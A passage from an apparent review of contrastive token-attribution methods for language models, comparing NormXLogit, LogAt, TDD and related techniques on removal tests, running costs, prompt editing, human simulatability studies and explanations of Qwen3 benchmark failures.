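Abbasi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 (7 billion parameters), DeBERTa and BERT on SST-2, MultiNLI, STS-B and QNLI, a dataset in which the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. The competing methods included integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. These are the AOPC results for two of the models.

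| Method | SST-2, Llama 2 | SST-2, BERT | MultiNLI, Llama 2 | MultiNLI, BERT | QNLI, Llama 2 | QNLI, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.256 | 0.245 | 0.421 | 0.361 | 0.284 | 0.273 |
| Gradient × input | 0.236 | 0.339 | 0.442 | 0.456 | 0.353 | 0.364 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.220 | 0.367 | 0.448 | 0.466 | 0.336 | 0.364 |
| DecompX | – | 0.574 | – | 0.585 | – | 0.460 |
| Embedding norm alone | 0.299 | 0.311 | 0.420 | 0.393 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
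| LogAt | 0.341 | 0.364 | 0.518 | 0.566 | 0.378 | 0.394 |
| NormXLogit | 0.341 | 0.423 | 0.519 | 0.556 | 0.363 | 0.402 |

NormXLogit beats every gradient method in eight of the nine combinations of model and classification dataset. The exception is DeBERTa on MultiNLI, where integrated gradients lead by 0.571 to 0.566. The most striking margin, 0.341 against 0.220 for Llama 2 on SST-2, arises in large part because all the gradient methods do worse there than a random order, which scores 0.256. The embedding norm alone scores 0.299, so its lead over random is about half of NormXLogit's.

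On BERT, DecompX and NormXLogit both find words that matter, but DecompX does so more reliably. It scores higher on all three datasets, most clearly on SST-2 (0.574 against 0.423). This comparison matters most for choosing between decomposition and position-readout scores, because DecompX follows what reaches the classification token, while NormXLogit reads final states that the prediction doesn't use.

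The norm's contribution is less clear. LogAt, which omits it, does equally well for Llama 2 on SST-2, and better for Llama 2 on QNLI and BERT on MultiNLI. Abbasi and colleagues also report how often the models still choose the correct label after the removals. For LogAt, these accuracy results disagree with AOPC, although the paper describes the two as consistent. LogAt beats the best gradient method in seven of nine combinations by AOPC, but in only one by accuracy. On MultiNLI with BERT, removing LogAt's top words leaves an average accuracy of 54.5%, against 42.7% for NormXLogit and 48.6% for integrated gradients, although LogAt had the highest AOPC of the three. The two measures can differ because a label may lose much of its probability and still come first. The norm seems to matter little when the methods are judged only by AOPC, but LogAt seems to need it when they are judged only by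 accuracy.

On STS-B, the test measures the correlation between the model's similarity ratings and the correct ones after words are removed, so lower is better. With DeBERTa, the embedding norm alone scores best (0.199), followed by NormXLogit (0.320) and LogAt (0.423), which is about the same as a random order (0.430). With Llama 2, LogAt alone is best (0.167, against 0.233 for NormXLogit), and with BERT, NormXLogit is best (0.281). Abbasi and colleagues attribute the norm's success to how the sentence pairs are built. The sentences are short and begin alike, and the rating often depends on rare words near the end, which tend to have large norms.

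That explanation is plausible, and it reveals a weakness in the test. If ranking words by norm can get the best score, even though the norm doesn't depend on the model's prediction, then a good score doesn't show that a method captures how the model processed a particular text.

The output heads in these experiments also have at most three outputs, rather than a full vocabulary. Abbasi and colleagues removed only words ranked for the label the model had predicted. The results support LogAt as a way to rank words for that label, but they don't show whether its scores for "writes" and "write" separate the evidence for one from the evidence for the other.

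### TDD on pairs of tokens

Feng and colleagues tested this kind of choice on the 11 BLiMP paradigms that Yin and Neubig used, with GPT-2 large, GPT-J, BLOOM, Pythia and Llama 2. The table shows the target's percentage share, averaged over the paradigms and the steps of each test.

| Method | GPT-2, restoring (higher is better) | GPT-2, removing (lower is better) | Llama 2, restoring | Llama 2, removing |
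|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 64.13 | 62.14 | 59.09 | 60.10 |
| Integrated gradients | 63.72 | 61.03 | 59.95 | 57.11 |
| Contrastive gradient norm | 63.69 | 61.12 | 59.79 | 57.78 |
| Contrastive gradient × input | 64.71 | 60.53 | 59.73 | 57.19 |
| TDD, forward | 67.28 | 57.60 | 62.80 | 52.69 |
| TDD, backward | 70.46 | 54.20 | 63.71 | 53.22 |
| TDD, bidirectional | 69.95 | 55.22 | 65.51 | 52.04 |

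All three variants beat all four competitors on both models, and the same holds for the averages of the other three. They also lead in larger models. On OPT with 30 billion parameters, the forward variant scores 67.24 in the restoring test, the backward variant 66.40 and the bidirectional variant 68.13, compared with 62.66 for contrastive gradient × input.

These figures are harder to interpret because the comparison doesn't include a random order, so we can't tell how much of a 64% share is due to a method's ranking and how much any ranking would get. The test also gives the backward variant an advantage over methods that use only the full prompt. The backward variant computes its scores by running the model on incomplete prompts and measuring the gap between target and foil, and the test does nearly the same thing, with space tokens in place of missing words.

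The forward variant can credit a verb's form to the wrong noun, and one paradigm shows how much this matters. In "The sketch of those trucks hasn't", the wrong noun is "trucks". These are the shares in the restoring test.

| Model | Attention rollout | Contrastive gradient × input | TDD, forward | TDD, backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 63.01 | 56.59 | 50.29 | 62.69 |
| GPT-J | 68.09 | 54.18 | 54.60 | 65.91 |
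| BLOOM | 67.05 | 57.34 | 50.11 | 66.56 |
| Pythia | 62.66 | 54.07 | 50.63 | 64.78 |
| Llama 2 | 62.71 | 50.59 | 48.89 | 59.49 |

With the forward ranking, four of the five models end up rating the two verbs about equally likely. The backward ranking does 11 to 16 points better. When Feng and colleagues remove words instead, the backward ranking also has the lowest shares, for example 40.42% on GPT-2. A share below 50% means that the model now rates the wrong verb as more likely, as expected if "sketch" was removed early and "trucks" stayed. Rollout ignores both target and foil but does best on the restoring test for four of the five models, so a method doesn't always need to be contrastive to do well on that test.

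Feng and colleagues also computed TDD from the target's probability alone, without the foil. On GPT-2, this lowered the backward variant's share in the restoring test from 70.46% to 67.48%. The foil therefore accounts for about half of the backward variant's lead over contrastive gradient × input. On Llama 2, the same change made almost no difference to the restoring test (63.75% against 63.71%) but worsened the removal result by two points.

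They also turned classification into a choice among vocabulary tokens. They added "It was" to SST-2 film reviews and used several words that fit the correct label as targets and several that fit the other label as foils. On GPT-2, restoring words in bidirectional TDD's order produced an average share of 63.30%, against 56.27% for contrastive gradient × input. The lead was smaller on news articles sorted by topic (69.48% against 66.34%).

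### Running costs

The position readouts are fast to compute. On BERT with texts of 512 tokens, Abbasi and colleagues measured 0.36 seconds per text for NormXLogit, 0.78 for the gradient norm, 1.79 for integrated gradients and 2.36 for DecompX. For texts of 40 tokens, DecompX was almost as fast as NormXLogit.

The methods differ more in how much memory they need. A graphics card with 48 GB could process 750 texts of 512 tokens at once with NormXLogit, 100 with the simple gradient methods, two with integrated gradients and one with DecompX. At those batch sizes, NormXLogit took 0.0005 seconds per text. The gradient norm took about 15 times as long, and DecompX, the most faithful method on BERT, took several thousand times as long.

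TDD's running time depends on the variant. On Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, Feng and colleagues measured 0.14 seconds per prompt for the forward variant and 0.91 for the backward variant, compared with 0.60 for contrastive gradient × input. The backward variant becomes even slower relative to the others as prompts get longer. All three TDD variants used about 13% less memory than the gradient methods, which have to store intermediate results for the backward pass.

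### Editing prompts

If TDD finds the words that lead a model towards a certain continuation, changing those words should change the continuation. Feng and colleagues tried this with 1,225 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text from GPT-2. They used TDD to score how much each token in a prompt led the model towards toxic words, replaced the highest-scoring 15% in each prompt with space tokens, and let the model write 20 more tokens. Perspective API, an automatic classifier, rated the results.

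The average toxicity fell from 0.49 to 0.20. It fell to 0.24 when the words were chosen by contrastive gradient norm, and to 0.26 when they were chosen by contrastive gradient × input. Blocking the toxic words in the output instead gave 0.36. The text remained about as fluent as before, as measured by how well a larger GPT-2 could predict it.

For sentiment, they replaced only the highest-scoring word in each of 5,000 neutral prompts with the word "positive" or "negative". Inserting "negative" raised the share of negative continuations from 48% to 87%, and inserting "positive" raised the share of positive ones from 52% to 78%.

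The control experiments in the appendix put these numbers in a different light.

| Words to replace | Toxicity | Negative continuations | Positive continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 48% | 52% |
| Random | 0.31 | 81% | 72% |
| TDD with target and foil swapped | 0.33 | 80% | 71% |
| TDD | 0.20 | 87% | 78% |

Replacing words at random achieves about three fifths of TDD's reduction in toxicity and roughly four fifths of its change in sentiment, so most of the effect comes from the replacement itself. The choice of words also matters, particularly for toxicity, but less than Feng and colleagues suggest when they conclude that TDD succeeds mainly because it finds the right words. The result for sentiment is to be expected, since the word "negative" affects what follows wherever it appears. In one of their examples, TDD selects "simply" as the negative cue in "In the end, that probably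 means simply", although the word is not obviously negative, and the model's continuation becomes cheerful once "positive" replaces it.

Three human annotators also rated 300 of the texts on a scale from 1 to 5. TDD scored 3.76 for absence of toxicity, and the next-best method, which changes the model's feed-forward blocks, scored 3.69.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on a newer model, Mistral 7B, in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*. TDD lowered toxicity from 0.53 to 0.36. Their own method, which learns how much extra attention each input token needs to make the target more likely, lowered it to 0.24. The share of negative continuations rose from 53.6% to 75.4% with TDD and to 89.7% with their method. TDD's edits still work on Mistral, but less well than on GPT-2 and less well than the newer method.

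### TDD in longer prompts

BLiMP prompts contain only a few words. Zhang and colleagues also compared the methods on questions that require facts from long texts. They removed the lowest-ranked tokens first and checked whether the model still answered correctly. With half the tokens removed, Qwen3 14B answered 77.3% of the questions correctly under TDD's ranking, 79.6% under the gradient norm's and 45.5% when every token had the same score. With 90% removed, the figures were 39.1%, 41.0% and 3.6%. TDD identifies useful tokens in this test, but it no longer outperforms gradients.

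The best earlier method in this comparison was AT2, from *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025). It learns to use the model's attention weights to predict the effects of removing input tokens. With AT2, 56.0% of the answers stayed correct after 90% of the tokens were removed.

In another test, Zhang and colleagues hid a password in a long irrelevant text and asked the model for it. They measured what share of the total score went to the instructions, the sentence with the password and the question. With Llama 2 and a text of about 1,000 tokens, TDD gave these parts 15.6% of the total, which is twice their share of the tokens but less than AT2's 21.2%. At 4,000 tokens, TDD gave them 3.4%. An explanation that ranks the password first could still get a low percentage, because thousands of tiny scores on irrelevant words can add up to more than a few large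 ones.

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, report a test that the backward variant of TDD failed. They put a passage from a story before a science passage, asked a question about the science, and subtracted the scores on the story from the scores on the relevant words. Backward TDD scored between −0.27 and −0.36 on all four models, so it gave the story more credit than the relevant words. HETA scored between 4.25 and 5.10. But by the paper's formula, the scores for a text add up to one, and HETA never produces negative scores, so its result shouldn't exceed 1. The scale of these numbers is therefore unclear, even if the order of the methods is right.

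Pramanik and colleagues also object that TDD treats correlation as causation by reading hidden states through the output head. The objection is fair for the forward variant and LogAt. But the backward variant withholds words from the model and observes the result, so its scores have a causal basis, though only for the fragments it uses.

### Texts unlike anything in training

A well-known weakness of removal tests is that they produce text unlike what the model learned from. If a review loses a third of its words and the model's confidence falls, we don't know whether the lost information or the damage to the text was responsible. Feng and colleagues' restoring test is an extreme case, because it starts from a prompt made up entirely of space tokens. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that, in models tuned to follow instructions, garbled text may trigger unwanted behaviour such as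 a refusal, and that these models may answer from what they learned in training, whatever the prompt contains.

One response is to alter the input only in ways that occurred in the model's training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes this a condition of faithfulness, so a test that masks words is valid only if the model was trained on masked contexts. BERT partly meets this condition because it was trained to fill in masked words, but it was not trained to classify reviews with half the words masked. Tests that delete words from a Llama 2 prompt or fill the prompt with space tokens do not meet the condition.

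A test can also remove a word's information without leaving a visible gap. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) treats the word as unknown instead of absent, so its position stays but any token in the vocabulary could fill it. Removing "sister" from "The sister of doctors" in effect means averaging the predictions over "brother", "sons", "work" and every other candidate, weighted by how likely each is. The individual texts are then mostly natural. The result also means something slightly different, since it now measures what "sister" adds to what the model would have guessed from the rest of the prompt.

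Cohen-Wang and colleagues leave the text unchanged and block attention to the removed tokens in every layer. The model also never did this computation in training, but the method adds no strange symbol to the input.

*Noiser* (2025) points out that removing or keeping whole words treats all the selected words alike, whatever their scores. In soft versions of the tests, a word with a score of 0.9 has a 90% chance of being kept, and a word with a score of 0.1 has a 10% chance. These tests measure how far the model's whole output distribution moves and don't use a foil.

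In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) found a flaw in this procedure. Suppose two methods rank four words in the same order, one with scores of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 and the other with 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7. The first method keeps 1.2 words on average and the second keeps 3. The second will probably seem to preserve the prediction better simply because it keeps more of the text. Huang and Chan correct for this by raising all of a method's scores to a common power, chosen so that every method keeps the same number of words on average. A power of about 4.6 turns the second method's scores into 0.62, 0.19, 0.19 and 0.19, which also keeps 1.2 words on average.

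Their correction makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't make the inputs more natural. Each removed word becomes a vector of zeros, which never represents a word in a language model's training. With Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, their own gradient method did well when they removed important words, but no method was best overall when they kept the important words.

Huang and Chan run each test in two ways, either letting the model recompute its attention weights for the altered text or keeping the weights from the original. A decomposition that holds the attention weights fixed describes the second case. If it did well with fixed weights but badly with recomputed ones, its arithmetic would be sound but its assumption about attention would be wrong.

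The simplest safeguard is to compare against a random ranking that removes the same number of tokens, as Sun does. Random removal also damages the text, so a method that does much better must be finding something more specific. The comparison is imperfect because removing words that hold a sentence together does more damage than removing others. Tests that keep words have the same problem. In their tests of DePass, Hong and colleagues found that attention-based rankings had a slight lead when words were kept, which they attribute to these rankings preserving the broad structure of the text.

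### When another word says the same

Removing one word at a time fails when a second word carries the same information. Abbasi and colleagues give the example "The movie is mediocre, maybe even bad." Removing either "mediocre" or "bad" leaves the sentence negative, so each word seems unimportant. They offer this as one reason Value Zeroing, which silences one word at a time, did poorly on SST-2.

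AOPC avoids part of the problem because it removes the top-ranked words together. In an invented example, the probability of "negative" is 0.95 for the whole sentence, 0.93 with either "mediocre" or "bad" removed, and 0.40 with both removed. A ranking with both words at the top gets credit for a drop of 0.55 once the test has removed two words. An erasure score gives each word only 0.02, so a minor word might easily rank between them. LogAt has an advantage here because it is computed from each word's own state, and "mediocre" can get a high logit for "negative" whether or not "bad" follows.

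Redundancy can also make a method do well on one kind of test and badly on the other. Keeping "bad" is enough to preserve the prediction, but one has to remove both words to destroy it. A method that ranks "bad" first and "mediocre" last would therefore do well when the test restores words and badly when it removes them. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) reports both kinds of result for Llama 3.1 8B, where a good ranking scores low on removal and high on recovery. Gradient × input scores 34.1 on removal and 63.2 on recovery for questions about a passage, but 82.7 and 84.3 for film reviews. Removing the top words may have nearly the same effect as keeping them in film reviews because long reviews repeat their verdict in many places, though a poor ranking would produce the same pattern.

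A method can do well in a removal test by finding only a few strong words. *DMDIntel* (2026) found that on HateXplain, a dataset of hate speech, removing the words picked out by integrated gradients caused large drops in accuracy because they included explicit terms, but the method missed less obvious words that mattered in context.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues deal with redundancy by removing many random subsets, each about half of the tokens or sentences, and checking whether the sum of the scores in what remains predicts the probability of the model's output. For the review, a linear fit to all four combinations gives each word a score of 0.275, the average of its effect with the other word present (0.02) and absent (0.53). The two scores add up to the joint drop of 0.55, but they don't show that either word would have been enough, because a sum of separate scores has no term for the combination.

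This approach normally takes dozens of model runs for every text. AT2 is instead trained once, which takes about as much computation as 64,000 runs, and then scores each new text in less than half the time of a single run. On Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini, it predicted the effects of removals about as well as fits made separately for each text, and better than gradients did. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fit and test their scores on the probability of the text the model actually wrote, so a contrastive explanation would require fitting them to the logit difference between target and foil instead.

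## Comparing thousands of foils, and testing explanations on people

A contrastive explanation covers one foil at a time, but a vocabulary contains tens of thousands of them. Yin and Neubig looked for a way to group them. They expected that ruling out linguistically similar foils would require similar evidence. If "James" is evidence against "she", it should also be evidence against "her" and "hers", and we could then treat all three as part of one decision about gender.

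### Sorting 10,000 foils

They took the ten most frequent words in each major part of speech as targets, and the 10,000 most frequent tokens in the vocabulary as foils. For each target, they drew 500 random sentences from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and computed GPT-2's contrastive scores for every foil in every sentence. That makes five million explanations per target, so they used only the two gradient methods. Erasure, which reruns the model for each input word, would have taken too much computation.

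They then joined each foil's scores from all 500 sentences into one vector and grouped the vectors with k-means, which divides points into a chosen number of groups so that each point lies near its group's average. For comparison, they looked up the tokens whose embeddings are closest to the embedding of each group's most frequent foil.

| Target | Some foils in one cluster | Some nearest neighbours of the first foil |
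|---|---|---|
| he | she, her, herself, hers | her, he, they, we, it |
| man | fruit, mouse, ship, acid, glass | fruits, meat, flower, tomato |
| page | tabs, pages, icons, boxes, doors | tab, apps, files, browser |
| black | Asian, Chinese, English, Italian | Asians, Chinese, African, Japanese |

The neighbours of "she" are pronouns of any gender and number, but its cluster contains only female ones. The neighbours of "fruit" are mostly words for food, while its cluster contains singular nouns that have little in common except that they don't refer to people. Yin and Neubig call these nouns inanimate, though they include "mouse" and "fish". "Tabs" has singular and plural neighbours, but its cluster contains only plurals. "Black" also has a second cluster, mostly colours, so the method separates two senses of the same target.

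The results for "girl" show most clearly why one list of important words can't explain the choice of a token. The foils for "girl" fall into four groups, and different input words favour "girl" over each group.

| Foils | Input words that favour "girl" |
|---|---|
| woman, manager, friend | "Meredith", "young" |
| Jack, Robin, James | "Veronica", "she", "tall" |
| Sarah, Elizabeth, Susan | adjectives and determiners |
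| window, fruit, box | "delegate", "invented" |

When the target is "he" and the foil is a man's name, an earlier occurrence of that name pushes GPT-2 towards "he". GPT-2 apparently tends to follow a name with a pronoun instead of repeating the name. Yin and Neubig found no clusters that separate singular from plural pronouns, although BLiMP treats that distinction as a paradigm of its own. When GPT-2 chose a pronoun of the wrong gender, they often found that a gender-neutral name, or names and pronouns of the other gender, had influenced the choice.

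### Do foils in a cluster belong to one decision?

The arithmetic weakens the inference from shared evidence to a shared decision. For gradient × input, the contrastive score is the target's score minus the foil's. Suppose "James" scores 5 for "he", 1 for "she" and 2 for "her". The contrastive scores are 4 against "she" and 3 against "her", which differ by 1. With another target for which "James" scores 7, they become 6 and 5, and still differ by 1. The target shifts all the foils' vectors by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the distances between them or the clusters. Unless the scores are rescaled first, the target matters only through the choice of sentences. A cluster of female pronouns therefore shows that input words affect these pronouns' logits in similar ways, which would be just as true if the target were "table". The gradient norm avoids this problem because it takes absolute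 values after subtracting.

Foils can also end up in the same group simply because their unembedding vectors are similar. The gradient of a foil's logit depends on the foil only through that vector, so two tokens with nearly the same vector get nearly the same explanation in any sentence. The comparison with embedding neighbours helps check for this, since GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its input embeddings and its output head. But the comparison is uneven, because it sets the most frequent members of a large group beside the 20 tokens closest to a single foil. Running k-means on the embeddings themselves would be fairer, and it might well produce a group of plural nouns too.

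Some clusters also lack a clear linguistic meaning. The printed clusters for "five" and "back" both begin with "the", "to", "a" and "in", which are very common words but hardly one kind of alternative. Many of the 10,000 foils were also unlikely next words. The cluster for "page" includes "teeth" and "stairs", though the example sentence is about NBC creating a "sub…page". We learn which words would separate "page" from "teeth", but GPT-2 was probably never close to choosing "teeth".

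The clusters are most useful as a source of hypotheses. To test one, we could replace "James" with "Anna" and see whether the scores of the female pronouns all rise together relative to "he". If they did, the evidence word would have the same effect on the whole group, though the model might still produce that effect through several mechanisms.

### Can people predict GPT-2's choice?

Yin and Neubig also tested whether the scores help people predict what a model does, a property called simulatability. They recruited ten graduate students in machine learning. In each trial, a student saw the input to GPT-2 and two candidate words, and guessed which word GPT-2 had given a higher probability. In four of the five conditions, the student also saw coloured highlights that explained the model's choice, and said whether they had helped.

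Ten of the 20 word pairs came from BLiMP, such as "is" and "are" or "himself" and "herself". The other ten were words that GPT-2 often confuses in Wikipedia text, such as "wine" and "grape" or "son" and "brother". Each pair had to be confusable in both directions. Each student worked through ten pairs with 40 sentences per pair, and all 40 sentences for a pair used the same randomly chosen condition. This gave 4,000 judgements, or 800 per condition.

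Yin and Neubig balanced the sentences so that each word was correct half the time and GPT-2 was right half the time, so always guessing the correct word would score 50%. The table shows the students' accuracy in per cent.

| Explanation | All cases | GPT-2 right | GPT-2 wrong | Rated useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.38 | 74.50 | 48.25 | – |
| Gradient × input | 64.00 | 78.25 | 49.75 | 62.12 |
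| Contrastive gradient × input | 65.62 | 79.00 | 52.25 | 63.88 |
| Erasure | 63.12 | 79.00 | 47.25 | 46.50 |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.62 | 77.00 | 52.25 | 64.88 |

Adding a foil raised accuracy by 1.6 points for gradient × input and 1.5 points for erasure, or 13 and 12 more correct guesses out of 800 judgements. Compared with no explanation, the contrastive versions raised accuracy by 4.2 and 3.2 points.

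The advantage of the foil comes mostly from the cases where GPT-2 was wrong. In those cases, adding the foil raised accuracy by 2.5 points for gradient × input and 5 for erasure. Where GPT-2 was right, the foil raised accuracy by 0.75 points for one method and lowered it by 2 for the other. Help with the wrong cases would be more valuable, since people expect a model to choose the correct word and most need an explanation when it doesn't. But even the best result on those cases, 52.25%, is only 209 correct guesses out of 400, and random guessing would do at least as well about one time in five.

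Across the two methods, students got 1,042 of 1,600 judgements right with a foil and 1,017 of 1,600 without one, a gain of about 1.6 points. If the judgements were independent, its standard error would be about 1.7 points, slightly more than the gain. They weren't independent, because they came in blocks of 40 with the same student, word pair and condition. Each condition had only 20 blocks. Yin and Neubig fitted a statistical model that allows for differences between students and between word pairs, and estimated the effect on accuracy at 1.5 points. The p-value was 0.050, right at the usual threshold for significance.

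The same analysis estimates a gain of 2.6 points when GPT-2 was right and a loss of 1.0 when it was wrong, but the raw averages show a loss of 0.6 and a gain of 3.75, respectively. Either the adjustment for students and word pairs reversed both signs, or the two tables describe different comparisons. In either case, the overall gain is weak evidence of a benefit, and the real benefit could be small or zero.

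The effect on students' opinions of the explanations is clearer, at least for erasure, where the share rated useful rose from 46.5% to 64.9%. Students were also more accurate when they rated an explanation useful (for contrastive erasure, 70.5% against 53.7% when they did not). Yin and Neubig take this as a sign that people can to some extent recognise useful explanations. But an explanation may also seem useful because the sentence is easy, or because the highlights agree with a guess the student had already made.

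The test is also fairly easy to pass, because the students saw an explanation of the very choice they had to guess. A highlighted plural noun, for example, could give away a plural verb. Yin and Neubig considered this less of a concern for highlights than for other kinds of explanation. Still, a good score shows that people can read the answer off the highlights, but not that they could predict GPT-2's choice in a new sentence.

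### Later studies with people

These results are from 2022 and used GPT-2, and no study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the test with contrastive token scores on a newer model. The closest prediction test uses explanations that a model writes about itself. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 participants a yes/no question with GPT-4's answer and asked them to predict its answer to an altered version of the question. For instance, "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" might become "Could a cheetah outrun a sports car?" The explanation doesn't give away the answer participants have to predict, because it was written for the original question.

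Accuracy rose from 61.4% without the explanation to 63.4% with it, while average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The explanation may therefore have left people worse calibrated than before. Some participants abandoned a correct guess because of a plausible detail in the explanation that had no bearing on GPT-4's next answer.

Researchers increasingly use language models in place of human participants in such tests because human studies are hard to scale. In Hong and Roth's experiments, explanations improved a weaker model's predictions by about 30 points on average and a stronger model's by about 15, but people's by only two. On the questions that people also answered, the model's yes/no predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) also cautions that a simulating model can bypass the explanation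 altogether. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) put attribution scores into words and found that naming the most influential sentence helped more than naming influential tokens. Its predictor was a language model, so the result may not carry over to people.

There is better evidence that contrast itself can help people, but it comes from a different task. In Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues' *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2025), 628 participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictitious people. They solved five cases alone, then 14 with or without advice from a simulated AI, depending on the condition, and then five more alone. One group read reasons for the AI's choice. Another read only how that choice differed from the one a layperson would probably have made, which the researchers predicted from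 other people's answers. The second group did significantly better on the final cases, and the two groups were similarly accurate while the advice was available.

A randomly chosen foil was less effective than a predicted one, but the difference was only marginally significant. If the difference holds up, it suggests that the best foil is the word the reader expected, which may not be the model's second choice. However, the study measured what people learned about exercise, not whether they could predict the AI.

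Two other recent studies raise doubts about using coloured words to explain a model. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, 2026) had 166 participants compare two explanations of a classifier that detects fake reviews. One highlighted words using layer-wise relevance propagation, and the other was a list of reasons written by a language model. Participants preferred the written reasons on average, with mean ratings from 0.83 for mental effort to 1.33 for satisfaction on scales from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (written reasons much better). Fake and genuine reviews use much the same vocabulary, so this is a hard case for highlighting. The ratings also measure only plausibility, because participants couldn't check whether the written reasons were the classifier's. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*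 (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) had 18 computer science students try a tool for exploring language models. The tool's heatmap of token scores got the lowest median rating for ease of use in the study, 3 out of 5.

Letting people experiment with the model doesn't clearly solve the problem. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, gave 32 non-experts a tool that applies the output head at every layer and lets them move hidden states between prompts. Another 29 used an interactive guide to the transformer's architecture. The first group answered an average of 7.44 of 13 questions about language models correctly and the second 8.66, a difference too uncertain to show which tool taught more. Participants also rated how well they could explain why a model gave one response "rather than a different one". Those ratings rose for more people in the first group, but this difference was also too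 uncertain to show which tool helped more.

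## Explaining wrong tokens on current benchmarks

In the grammar tests and in Yin and Neubig's study with students, researchers had picked both candidate words in advance. A model's mistakes on ordinary tasks don't come with such a pair, so when Tan and colleagues applied contrastive scores to failures on four standard benchmarks, they first had to identify the wrong token and the token that should have appeared instead.

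IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions about form, such as a ban on commas. GAIA2 gives agents tasks in a simulated environment with messages, files and calendars. MATH contains mathematics problems, and EvalPlus contains programming tasks. The failures came from small Qwen3 models, with 4 billion parameters for GAIA2 and 0.6 billion for the other benchmarks. The models always wrote their most probable token, so each wrong token had the highest probability at its position.

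### Finding the pair

The target is the first token at which the answer leaves a correct path. Four language models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, each proposed a target, and human annotators checked the cases in which at least two agreed. On IFEval, MATH and EvalPlus, at least two models chose the same token in 56% to 74% of cases, and tokens within three positions of each other in 87% to 89%. Agreement within three positions is less useful here because a logit difference applies to a single position, and three tokens earlier the model was choosing between different words.

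For the foil, Tan and colleagues chose the highest-ranked of the model's ten most probable tokens at that position that would lead to a more correct answer. If there was none, they searched the top ten of a larger Qwen3 model, and if that failed too, they supplied a token by hand. Replacing the wrong token with the foil had to return the answer to a correct path, and the wrong token's logit had to exceed the foil's by more than 1.

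| Benchmark | Failures | Average input tokens | No wrong token identified | No foil identified | Usable pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 265 | 54 | 0% | 67.3% | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | 300 | 12,374 | 5% | 68% | 17.0% |
| MATH | 91 | 116 | 6.7% | 37.7% | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | 270 | 169 | 43.3% | 36.8% | 19.6% |

Most of the remaining exclusions were answers that never ended. The threshold on the logit difference removed 13.3% of the failures on MATH and hardly any on the other benchmarks. The procedure excluded about four in five failures in total, most often because no single-token change would have corrected the answer.

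These percentages are approximate. The exclusions listed for IFEval leave 13.5% of the failures, not 20.8%. An appendix also gives 57 clean cases for the three benchmarks with short inputs, but the rates in the table imply about 145.

### The forbidden comma

Tan and colleagues then used AttnLRP to distribute the logit difference among the input tokens. Input tokens with positive scores support the wrong token, and those with negative scores support the foil. The researchers left out the first token of the text and other special tokens, which often get very large scores, and divided the remaining scores by the largest absolute value among them.

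In one IFEval case, the user asks for an itinerary for Japan in Shakespearean style and forbids commas. Qwen3 0.6B begins "In the land of thy golden halls" and then writes a comma. The foil is "and". One would expect the word "commas" in the instruction to get a negative score, meaning that it counts against the comma. It does in the 4B model but not in the 0.6B model, which Tan and colleagues describe as underweighting a relevant token.

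Their appendix reports that AttnLRP gives high importance to "not allowed" and "commas" for the same choice, which complicates this diagnosis. If the same is true of the smaller model, the scores must be positive, and mentioning commas made a comma more likely. The model would then have reacted to the word and missed the negation, which is a different fault from attending too little to the instruction. Running the prompt again with "colons" in place of "commas" would help distinguish the two faults.

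An EvalPlus case shows the opposite type of error, in which the model gives too much weight to an irrelevant token. The function `generate_integers(a, b)` has to return the even digits between two numbers, regardless of which is larger. After "for num in range", the model wrote "(a" where it needed "(min", so the code fails when a is the larger number. An earlier "(a" in the prompt got a high score, as one would expect if the model was copying it. That earlier token contributed much less in Qwen3 8B.

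### How often the input scores were enough

Tan and colleagues judged that input scores alone explained most of the cases on IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus. They judged the same for 34 of the 57 cases in their appendix, which include MATH but not GAIA2. Underweighting was the most common type on all four benchmarks. Among 20 IFEval cases, 70% showed only underweighting, 5% only overweighting and 25% both. Overweighting contributed more on EvalPlus and GAIA2.

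The high share of underweighting follows partly from how they defined it. Nearly any error fits the definition, because the words that favoured the foil can't have been strong enough if the wrong token outscored it. The label also depends on an annotator's view of which words the model ought to have used, and Jacovi and Goldberg wanted to keep such views out of judgements of faithfulness.

Before discussing the categories, two annotators agreed on the type of failure in only 39% to 58% of cases, depending on the benchmark, and on whether the scores explained the failure at all in 47% to 71%. After the discussion, agreement rose to 83% and 88% respectively, but they measured this only on EvalPlus. The types are useful for sorting cases, but their proportions depend as much on the annotators' conventions as on Qwen3.

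### "First" instead of a bracket

In another IFEval case, the user asks for two names for a new tonic. Each answer should include the keyword "brand", followed by the name in double angle brackets. The next line of the prompt begins "First repeat the request above word for word". Qwen3 0.6B repeats the request correctly, then writes "First". According to Tan and colleagues, it should instead open its answer with "<<". The logit difference is 5.25, which makes "First" about 190 times as probable as "<<".

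The simplest reading is that the model kept copying, since "First" follows the request in the prompt. The input scores fit this reading, with a large positive score for "First" and substantial negative scores for "<<" and "brackets". Tan and colleagues still count the case as unexplained by input scores, because the words favouring the foil had plenty of weight and the foil still lost by a wide margin.

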